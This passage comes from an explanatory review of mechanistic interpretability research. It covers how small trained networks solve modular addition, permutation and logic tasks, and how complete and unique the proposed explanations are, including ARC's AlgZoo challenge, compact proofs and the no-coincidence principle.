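where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in u, and likewise for v and w. Suppose that a neuron divides its weight evenly between two frequencies. Each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product of three by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together come to only 71 per cent of what one frequency would give.

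Using every frequency helps because the margin depends on the strongest wrong answer. With modulus 5, a network that uses only k = 1 has a margin of 0.69. Splitting the same budget equally between neurons with k = 1 and k = 2 raises the margin to 1.25, because no wrong answer is then close to the correct one on both circles.

The link from margins to training is less complete. Morwani and colleagues use an earlier theorem showing that the weights with the lowest penalised loss approach the maximum margin as the penalty on weight size shrinks towards zero, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds those weights. In experiments that met the theorem's assumptions, training did approach the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. With the more usual ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero, and an ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency accounted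 for about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's input weights.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers, and the ones that Nanda and colleagues studied use only a handful of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks without attention also use a few frequencies instead of all of them when they have more layers or learn their own embeddings, but say they don't know why.

The theorem is nonetheless a rare case in which researchers can derive a readable feature from a training pressure. It supports the typicality claim for a narrow class of networks. The counterexample shows that the pressure is needed to produce waves, because accuracy alone permits other weights. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, however, since an explicitly constructed network may have another kind of short description.

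Morwani and colleagues obtained a similar result for sparse parity, in which the network must compute whether an even or odd number of certain input bits are negative. The maximum-margin network gives those bits weights of equal size and all other bits zero weight.

### Rival explanations of permutation networks

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group multiplication. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation from the set, and every operation can be undone by another in the set or by itself. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The order of rearrangements matters, so ab (do b, then a) may differ from ba.

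Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all these tasks by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can represent each operation g by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

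The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

Their main network learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its output scores. These are the sign, which is +1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, and the standard representation, which assigns each rearrangement a four-by-four matrix. Keeping only the part of the scores that these two explain lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The embedding matrices could have had 120 independent directions but had only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the four-by-four matrix.

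Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with an identical set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and rejected this explanation. They found evidence that the networks multiply signs, which are single numbers, but none that they multiply larger matrices. They also found neurons whose weights are nearly constant on cosets. For a group of rearrangements, cosets are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the ace to position 3".

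Such a neuron could, for example, check whether ab moves the ace to position 3. The answer is determined by where b puts the ace and which position a moves to position 3. The neuron's weights for b can depend only on the first of these, and its weights for a only on the second. If matching positions have opposite weights, the neuron's input is zero exactly when ab moves the ace to position 3. Other neurons can make similar checks for other cards and positions, and together these checks identify the result without matrix multiplication.

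The two explanations can still predict the same scores. Suppose the network scores an answer c by counting the cards that c and ab put in the same position. The right answer gets 5 and every wrong answer gets at most 3. For the standard representation, the trace equals this count minus one, so an output that matches the trace is not evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this correlation for the kinds of coset they observed. Ablating everything associated with a representation also fails to distinguish the two explanations, because it removes the coset weights too.

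Chughtai and colleagues correctly identified which features the weights contain. If Stander and colleagues are correct, however, the network doesn't combine those features in the way Chughtai and colleagues proposed. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues fits this reading. It shows that for squaring networks and certain groups, including the rearrangements of up to five objects, each neuron in a maximum-margin solution has weights from a single representation. The theorem only describes what the weights contain, so it doesn't imply that the network carries out the three steps that Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

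The coset explanation also had a gap. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, sought an account that covers both findings. They point out that coset-like weights guarantee perfect accuracy only under several further conditions, and that Stander and colleagues had not explicitly checked how far their networks met those conditions. A network whose weights are nearly constant on cosets could still combine them in a way that gives wrong answers.

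In the card example, the two vocabularies describe the same weights. b can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, and one column of that matrix shows where b puts the ace. Weights that depend only on this position are therefore both constant on cosets and built from matrix entries. The remaining disagreement is about what the neurons do with these weights.

McCracken and colleagues see the coset result as support for their account, since approximate cosets include exact ones. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but acknowledge that they have not tested the groups between the extremes of simple rotations and all rearrangements.

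### Tracking a sequence of permutations

A harder version of the task gives the model a sequence of rearrangements and asks for the final order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes two algorithms for this. One, the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring rearrangements into longer and longer blocks, much like the shortcuts for finite-state machines that Liu, Ash and colleagues proved possible.

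The parity-associative algorithm works in two stages. The model first finds the parity of the result, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach. This needs only a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length. The model then works out the rest of the final order by a process like the associative algorithm. If three objects start in the order ABC, for example, an odd number of swaps leaves only the orders BAC, ACB and CBA, and the second stage chooses among them.

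The researchers knew of no earlier proposal to solve the problem this way, so a search for known algorithms could have missed it.

Activation patching can distinguish the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one. Researchers alter one rearrangement in the input, then patch in activations from the original run. In a parity-associative model, an alteration that leaves the parity unchanged disrupts only the second stage, so the patches that repair the answer follow the same pattern as in the associative algorithm. If the alteration changes the parity, those patches are not enough, because the separately computed parity is still wrong. Averaged over both kinds of alteration, patching a parity-associative model should therefore restore about 50 per cent of the accuracy in one region and all of it in another.

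This evidence shows the order in which the models combine information. Li, Guo and Andreas deliberately leave open how the second stage combines what remains once the parity is known, so their account is a readable outline of the mechanism but not a complete description.

Chughtai and colleagues' network also learned parity first, acquiring the sign representation after about 250 passes through the data and the standard representation only after about 50,000. The two tasks and architectures differ, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that networks learn an easy partial answer before the rest.

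### Where the networks agree

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality, the idea that separately trained networks learn the same things. The strong form holds that every network learns the same features and circuits, while the weak form holds that networks share general principles but apply them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The networks they trained differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order, so they rejected the strong form in favor of the weak one.

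Later work on modular addition supports the same division. Networks with different architectures and random initializations tend to learn periodic features, usually with different frequencies. They also differ in how much of the multiplication happens in attention, and in deeper networks it is less clear which functions individual neurons compute. Someone who knows the general principle knows what to look for in a new network but still has to examine it to find its frequencies and how it combines them.

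The degree of convergence also depends on how detailed the description is. "It narrows down the answer with several periodic signals" covers both the Clock and the Pizza, but only a more specific description predicts that a Pizza network restricted to one circle will fail on numbers that lie opposite each other. Similarly, for permutation tracking, "it combines rearrangements in blocks" covers much of both algorithms but leaves out the separate parity signal that patching can reveal.

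The evidence for the typicality claim is stronger for modular addition than for brackets, because researchers have found the same kind of readable feature in hundreds of modular addition networks and can partly explain why training produces it. The evidence is weaker for complete mechanisms than for these features. McCracken and colleagues' results make it plausible that many networks with non-circular embeddings also use periodic neurons, but nobody has shown step by step how the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside get their answers.

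## How complete and how unique are the explanations found so far?

An explanation of a trained network may leave out some of what the network does, and a different explanation might pass the same tests.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

Even very small networks can be hard to explain completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks, as a challenge. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (individual weights), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to fully understand it.

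Both are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. With each new number x, the network updates its vector of hidden neurons:

h_new = ReLU(W h_old + w x)

Here W and w hold weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another matrix turns the hidden neurons' values into one score for each position.

ARC's standard for an explanation is a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights instead of from trial runs. One test compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. A stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up in bits the coincidences the explanation relies on and any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. A check that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit. ARC considers the network fully understood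 when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training had to produce some coincidences to make the network work, and a full explanation shouldn't need more than those.

The clearest example is a network with two hidden neurons and ten weights that picks the position of the second-largest number in a list of two, that is, the smaller one. ARC's analysis leads to a version with hand-set weights that is always right. It scores the first position x₁ − x₀ and the second x₀ − x₁. For the list 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

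The trained network only approximates this. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that change between six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to check the answers. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹. The remaining mismatch implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The explanation's surprise adds up as follows:

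| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation used to train this network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The comparison is informal, so even the best case depends partly on judgement.

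Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They are less sure that they fully understand this network.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could describe five of its neurons. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't:

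| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The other three compute related quantities, such as the largest number when one recent entry is left out. Using ten such maxima, the researchers hand-built a network that is right 99 per cent of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to parts of the hand-built one. Like the hand-set bracket transformers, it shows that a readable solution exists but not that training produced it.

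### Attempts at the 432-parameter network

Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One approximated the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance, but 95 per cent on some subsets of the data. The commenter called this far from complete by ARC's standards because large parts of the network remained unexamined.

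Keane found that accuracy rose to 100 per cent when all inputs except the two largest were zero, which makes the network easier to study. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. For a given sequence of active neurons, the network is linear, and one matrix can represent all the steps after the second of the two large numbers. But the matrix depends on the two numbers' positions, and ten positions allow 90 ordered pairs. An explanation with a separate matrix for each arrangement is closer to a table of cases than to a single procedure.

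Neither attempt, as posted, gave the estimate of accuracy that ARC had asked for, and no complete explanation of this network seems to have appeared since. ARC's later contest instead concerns feed-forward networks with random weights, which have not learned any task. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 go to methods that improve our understanding of how to estimate the behaviour of these networks.

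ARC's standard also differs somewhat from the one that matters for an interpretable mechanism. ARC wants an algorithm to produce the estimates, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". An estimate could meet ARC's standard even if no person could follow the reasoning behind it. A readable description could predict most of a network's answers and still fail the standard because it ignores small approximation errors.

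### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Another way to grade an explanation is to see how much it helps prove that the network is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward part, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

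The mechanism looks simple. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so in the list 10, 50, 48, 3, the 50 gets about twelve times as much weight as the 48, and the output favours 50.

A proof here is a computation that guarantees a minimum accuracy, and its length is the number of operations it takes. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network splits into separate paths. If the network is right on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers, such as 10, 50, 10, 3 and 48, 50, 48, 3, it must also be right on 10, 50, 48, 3. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

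The shortest proofs rely on the explanation itself. They use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size, and assume that everything left unexplained takes whatever values would do the most harm. The guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
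| Avoid iterating over all such lists | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores by size alone | 2²² | 67.5% |

With cruder ways of bounding the errors, the guarantee fell to about 30 per cent or to almost nothing.

The network is equally accurate in every row, but the number of failures the proof can rule out changes. The size of the number dominates the attention scores, accounting for a component about 600 times as strong as the next one. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, readable description of why such errors don't build up in practice.

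Assuming the worst case is a harsh test of an explanation, and Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might use typical-case arguments instead. Even so, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores depended more purely on size, where the explanation was more faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade accuracy and simplicity together. It lists the study of group-operation networks by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues as one of the later uses of the method.

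### A logic solver checked step by step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) had more success with a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. The task is to decide whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause contains two conditions joined by "or". For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is satisfiable because it holds when x₀ is true and the other two variables are false. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer classified 99.76 per cent of new formulas correctly.

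According to the researchers, the first layer collects the clauses. At the second condition of each clause, the layer attends mostly to that condition and the one before it. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against possible assignments of true and false to its five variables. There are only 32 such assignments, and a neuron typically responds to several of them. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable".

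The network tries possible assignments, although more efficient methods for 2-SAT exist. Its approach is interpretable but only suits small formulas, since 20 variables allow more than a million assignments.

To check this account, the researchers proposed a set of axioms for mechanistic explanations. The explanation must be a program whose steps line up with successive parts of the network. It also needs translations in both directions, one that reads symbols such as clauses from the activations and one that turns symbols back into activations. Four tests follow:

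- **Prefix equivalence:** After the program's first few steps, its symbols should match those read from the network at the same point.
- **Component equivalence:** Given the symbols read from the network just before a step, the program should produce the symbols read just after it.
- **Prefix replaceability:** Substituting the program's first few steps for the corresponding parts of the network should not change the output.
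- **Component replaceability:** Substituting a single step should not change the output either.

The prefix tests matter because steps that each make few errors can still fail when combined. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood used on its bracket classifier, compares outputs but doesn't directly compare intermediate states.

The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses decision trees, which can also express that satisfying a certain assignment makes a neuron less active. For both the first layer and the neurons, the prefix and component tests gave the same error rates. These are upper limits with 95 per cent confidence:

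| Part of the explanation | Symbols don't match | Replacement changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| First layer collects clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons, detailed version | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple version predicts the neurons less accurately than the detailed one but preserves the answer more often, so a test of the output alone would favour the less faithful version. To get the low error rates in the last column, the researchers also had to set the active neurons to an artificially high value. Without this, replacement changed the output for up to 13.5 per cent of formulas with the simple version and 24.9 per cent with the detailed one. The explanation therefore leaves out something about how strongly the neurons respond.

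Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, and the result depended on which differences between intermediate values counted. When they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the account passed with an error rate below 0.04 per cent. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the middle step had an error rate of 100 per cent.

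### A network that may not have learned its rule

Researchers usually choose the tasks they try to interpret, which may favour tasks with neat solutions. To avoid this, Stephen Casper released a one-layer transformer and publicly challenged others to find its mechanism and the secret rule that had produced its training labels. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. The 12,769 possible inputs form a square grid, with a row for each value of the first number and a column for each value of the second. The rule used three inequalities to divide this grid into regions.

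Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained most of the network's behaviour without finding the rule. They fixed the attention patterns at their averages, which left 92.9 per cent of the answers unchanged. In this simplified network, the answer for the numbers a and b is 1 approximately when two sums both pass a threshold:

u(a) + v(b) > s and u′(a) + v′(b) > t

The functions u, v, u′ and v′ are tables with one entry per token, and most entries follow no evident formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised its training data in compressed form and interpolated between the examples. The network is right on 98.6 per cent of all inputs, but they believed it had never learned the rule, so nobody could recover the rule from its weights. Casper accepted the solution with a qualification.

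A later post, *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, argues that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. In the picture of correct labels, with 1 as red and 0 as blue, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all red, or blue then red. According to the post, the network builds these patterns from simpler operations, such as making a whole row red or its right-hand part blue. Four of the 1,024 feed-forward neurons, chosen for these roles, reproduced 98.7 per cent of the network's answers by themselves. The attention patterns also mattered more than the first solution suggested. Letting two of the eight heads vary normally raised agreement with the full network from 92.9 to 98.9 per cent.

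Both accounts may be partly right. The second account's author suggests that the network could use row patterns but find the points where the colour changes by interpolation. Neither account recovers a formula for those points from the network. The author had not independently validated the row-pattern account, apart from building a transformer by hand that labels the picture in a similar way. The first account retained about 94 per cent accuracy under causal scrubbing, so if it is wrong and the row-pattern account is right, causal scrubbing failed to expose a false explanation.

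### Not found or not there?

Nobody seems to have found a complete explanation for ARC's 432-parameter network that a person can follow. One may still exist, and none of these studies proves that any network lacks such an explanation.

Casper's challenge shows how easily the two claims can be confused. The first solution needed four tables of 114 numbers each, and a reader could naturally have concluded that the network was just a compressed lookup table. A later description of the same network in terms of rows and colours made part of what had looked arbitrary seem more orderly.

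The answer also depends on how precise an explanation has to be. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" predicts nearly all the outputs of the networks that Gross and colleagues studied. It is inadequate only for a short proof that the networks are at least 99 per cent accurate. A network may therefore have a short explanation at one level of precision and none at a higher one, so we can't settle the necessity claim until we specify the level required.

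### Counting every explanation

When several explanations fit, it can be hard to choose among them, as with the rival accounts of group multiplication. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often several explanations fit, using feed-forward networks without attention that computed logic functions of two inputs. These networks were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

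Their main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true. A network could compute it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", and the two formulas have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and searched for explanations in two ways.

The researchers first searched all possible subnetworks for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way of assigning logic operations to the neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 536 ways per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

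They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

A single neuron shows why the interpretations multiply. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when only B is true, 0.6 when only A is true and 0.9 when both are. What the neuron represents depends on where one draws the line between false and true:

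| Cut-off | Neuron counts as true for | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | only B, only A, both | A or B |
| 0.5 | only A, both | A |
| 0.75 | both | A and B |

The operations assigned to later neurons must be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations but can leave many others.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm match. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

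These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, so the 159 matches involve only two algorithms. For understanding how a network computes XOR, which algorithm it uses matters much more than which neurons carry it out. XOR also has only four different inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, so the tests have few cases that could distinguish one explanation from another. When they trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. A richer task may therefore reduce the number of explanations, but the digit network shows that it can still leave more than one.

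Méloux and colleagues think preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough either, because they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that works entirely differently. They suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. Another option is to accept several explanations as long as each one lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. Physicists do something similar when they use Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

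### What a translation can smuggle in

In these experiments, the link between a neuron and a logical value was simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that any algorithm can match any network when the links can be arbitrarily complex, in which case the links themselves can perform the algorithm's computation.

Researchers who allow only linear translations avoid this, but they may miss a mechanism in a network that stores information in another way. The paper argues that without the restriction, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. The usual tests therefore can't identify a network's algorithm unless researchers also assume something about how networks encode information.

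When several explanations of a network pass the same test, the evidence that any one of them is faithful is weaker. Redwood's explanation of its bracket classifier, for example, would be less convincing if a quite different one passed causal scrubbing equally well. Having several passing explanations is not evidence that the network is opaque, because at least one of them is usually both readable and predictive.

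### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a partial reply, because circuits that look different may compute the same thing. The researchers studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", and has to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They ran three searches for each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, which produced 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

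The models may copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, even though the circuits found for each contained different connections. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also indicated that the activations were interchangeable.

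The differences probably arise because the search method removes connections one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. If two connections can do the same job, a small change in the data can decide which one the method removes. Even repeated searches with the same frequency band gave different circuits.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to answer from memory. In six models that used different parts for the two rules, the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

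This answers only part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised. Their networks allowed many choices of both where a computation takes place and what it is. The Pythia results show that one computation can be located in many ways, but the shared core is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, which doesn't specify the steps by which they copy a token. The researchers also did not test whether rare and common tokens differ in the features inside each component, and their transfer test could miss differences in accuracy smaller than one or two percentage points.

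## Are there general reasons to expect competence to bring readable structure?

Studying individual networks can show that some contain readable mechanisms, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Researchers have therefore also looked for general arguments, based on what any network must do to succeed at a task, what training favours, or how large systems behave.

### Too many strings to memorise

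With one bracket type there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², strings of length 40, and 6,564,120,420 of them are balanced. The classifiers described earlier were trained on 10⁵ to 10⁶ strings. Even if a million training strings were all balanced and of length 40, they would include only about one in 6,600 of the balanced strings. A table of the training strings would fail on nearly every new one. The network couldn't store the complete list either, because storing an arbitrary set of that size takes about 58 billion bits, while 100,000 weights of 32 bits each hold 3.2 million. A network that classifies new strings correctly must therefore use some regularity in them.

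This argument works only if the test is demanding. Balanced strings are so rare that a network that rejected everything would be right on 99.4 per cent of random strings of length 40, and the equal-count rule would be right on 88 per cent. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean 110 million misclassified strings of that length, which could include a whole class of failures, such as the tricky strings that Redwood's classifier got wrong.

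The argument's weakest step is the last, from "not a list of strings" to "a readable rule". A network could store thousands of fragments and combine them in ways that no one can summarise. The argument is relevant to the necessity claim because it covers every network that passes the test, but it rules out only one kind of unreadable solution, the list of strings.

### Does training prefer simple rules?

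If training favours simple solutions, the fragments become less likely. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave random weights to networks with seven binary inputs and found that functions with highly compressible tables of answers came up repeatedly. There are 2¹²⁸ ways (about 3 × 10³⁸) to assign a yes or no to every combination of inputs, so if random weights produced them all equally often, the same one would almost never appear twice. Training starts from random weights, so it may tend to reach the compressible functions first.

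*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports a similar bias in transformers, but measures simplicity by sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of symbols that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Transformers were biased towards functions with low average sensitivity.

The choice of measure matters for brackets. Flipping any bracket in a string with equal counts makes the counts unequal, so both the equal-count rule and the nested rule have a sensitivity of 40 at every string of length 40 that they accept. The averages differ because the nested rule accepts far fewer strings:

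| Rule | Share of all strings accepted | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-count | 12.5% | 10.0 |
| Nested | 0.6% | 0.48 |

The nested rule is much simpler than the equal-count rule when measured by sensitivity, but the equal-count rule is simpler when measured by description length, because it is the nested rule with one condition removed. The networks that Li and colleagues trained don't show which measure matters, since weight decay pushed some designs towards one rule and some towards the other.

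A simple function also doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism. The measurements cover only the answers a network gives, and Wen and colleagues showed that networks giving the same answers can have very different attention patterns. The maximum-margin theorem for modular addition does describe a network's internals, but only for a narrow class of networks without attention. Simplicity bias is evidence for the typicality claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often what is simple for a network is also simple for a person. It can't support the necessity claim, because a tendency of training doesn't rule out networks that training rarely produces.

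### What good prediction requires

Suppose a source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random symbol, and starts again. An observer who joins at an unknown moment can't be sure which step comes next, but each symbol narrows it down:

| Seen so far | Next step emits 0 | Next step emits 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
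| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three middle columns are the observer's belief state. A long-established result in computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, extends the Myhill–Nerode argument to random sources. It shows that to make the best possible predictions, a predictor must summarize two pasts differently if they imply different odds for the future. The belief state contains all the information that such a summary needs.

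Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers trained on sources of this kind. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and a linear map from the final residual stream recovered that pattern. For another source, where different beliefs can imply the same odds for the next symbol, the researchers recovered the pattern only when they combined activations from several layers. The network no longer needs to distinguish such beliefs when it predicts the next symbol. In the table above, for instance, "nothing" and "10" give the same odds.

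The theorem concerns a device that must carry its summary forward. A transformer can look back at the input instead, so by the earlier argument about counting states, it doesn't have to store the full belief state in any one vector. Experiments found that these transformers did so anyway, which supports the typicality claim for small sources whose structure the researchers already knew. This finding is about what the activations contain, and the network might update the belief state by steps that nobody has described.

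For bracket strings, the belief state is the stack of open brackets, because a prefix read from the start determines which brackets are open.

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about action. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to it, and can get from any state to any other. It is given multi-step goals, and its chance of achieving each one must be at least a fixed proportion of the best possible chance. The theorem shows how to use the agent's choices alone to work out the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action in each state leads to each next state.

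The method estimates the unknown probability that an action succeeds from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose the agent will try the action ten times and can aim for either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. Its first move reveals which goal it chose. If it chooses "more than 6" when *r* is 6 but "at most 7" when *r* is 7, it behaves as if the probability were about 0.7. Longer goals give finer estimates, with an error limit that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the goal's length. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals.

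Such a world model is a property of the agent's behaviour. An enormous table of correct choices would meet the theorem's conditions, and one could extract the same probabilities from it. The theorem therefore shows, at Marr's computational level, that a competent agent's choices must encode facts about its environment, but it does not show what mechanism produces those choices.

### Coincidences that need a reason

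The closest thing to a general argument for the necessity claim comes from mathematics. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers explains this belief by a no-coincidence principle, which says that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, someone ought to be able to explain why this is unsurprising, even if the explanation fell short of a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies the idea to neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in its structure accounted for it.

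To make the principle precise, ARC replaced networks with reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3*n* bits in such a way that one can always recover the input from the output. The coincidence is a property P: no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that ends in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random scrambling, each would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also does, so one would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none at all is roughly

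(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, and for obvious reasons. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that a fast checking procedure exists that takes a circuit and a string of advice, and that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of reasonable length makes the checker accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

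"Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow at most as a fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as an explanation by describing whatever structure could make the property hold. It doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may accept a few circuits that lack the property.

The 99 per cent matters because with 100 per cent the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes to be false. The weaker version is unproven, and one of its proponents acknowledges in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false too. There is little evidence for it. In ARC's experiments with small circuits, those that had the property also had very obvious structure. An analogous statement about counting triangles in networks of points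 turned out to be true, but for a reason that the researchers found uninteresting. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, given an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones, but this helps only if the weakened version is true.

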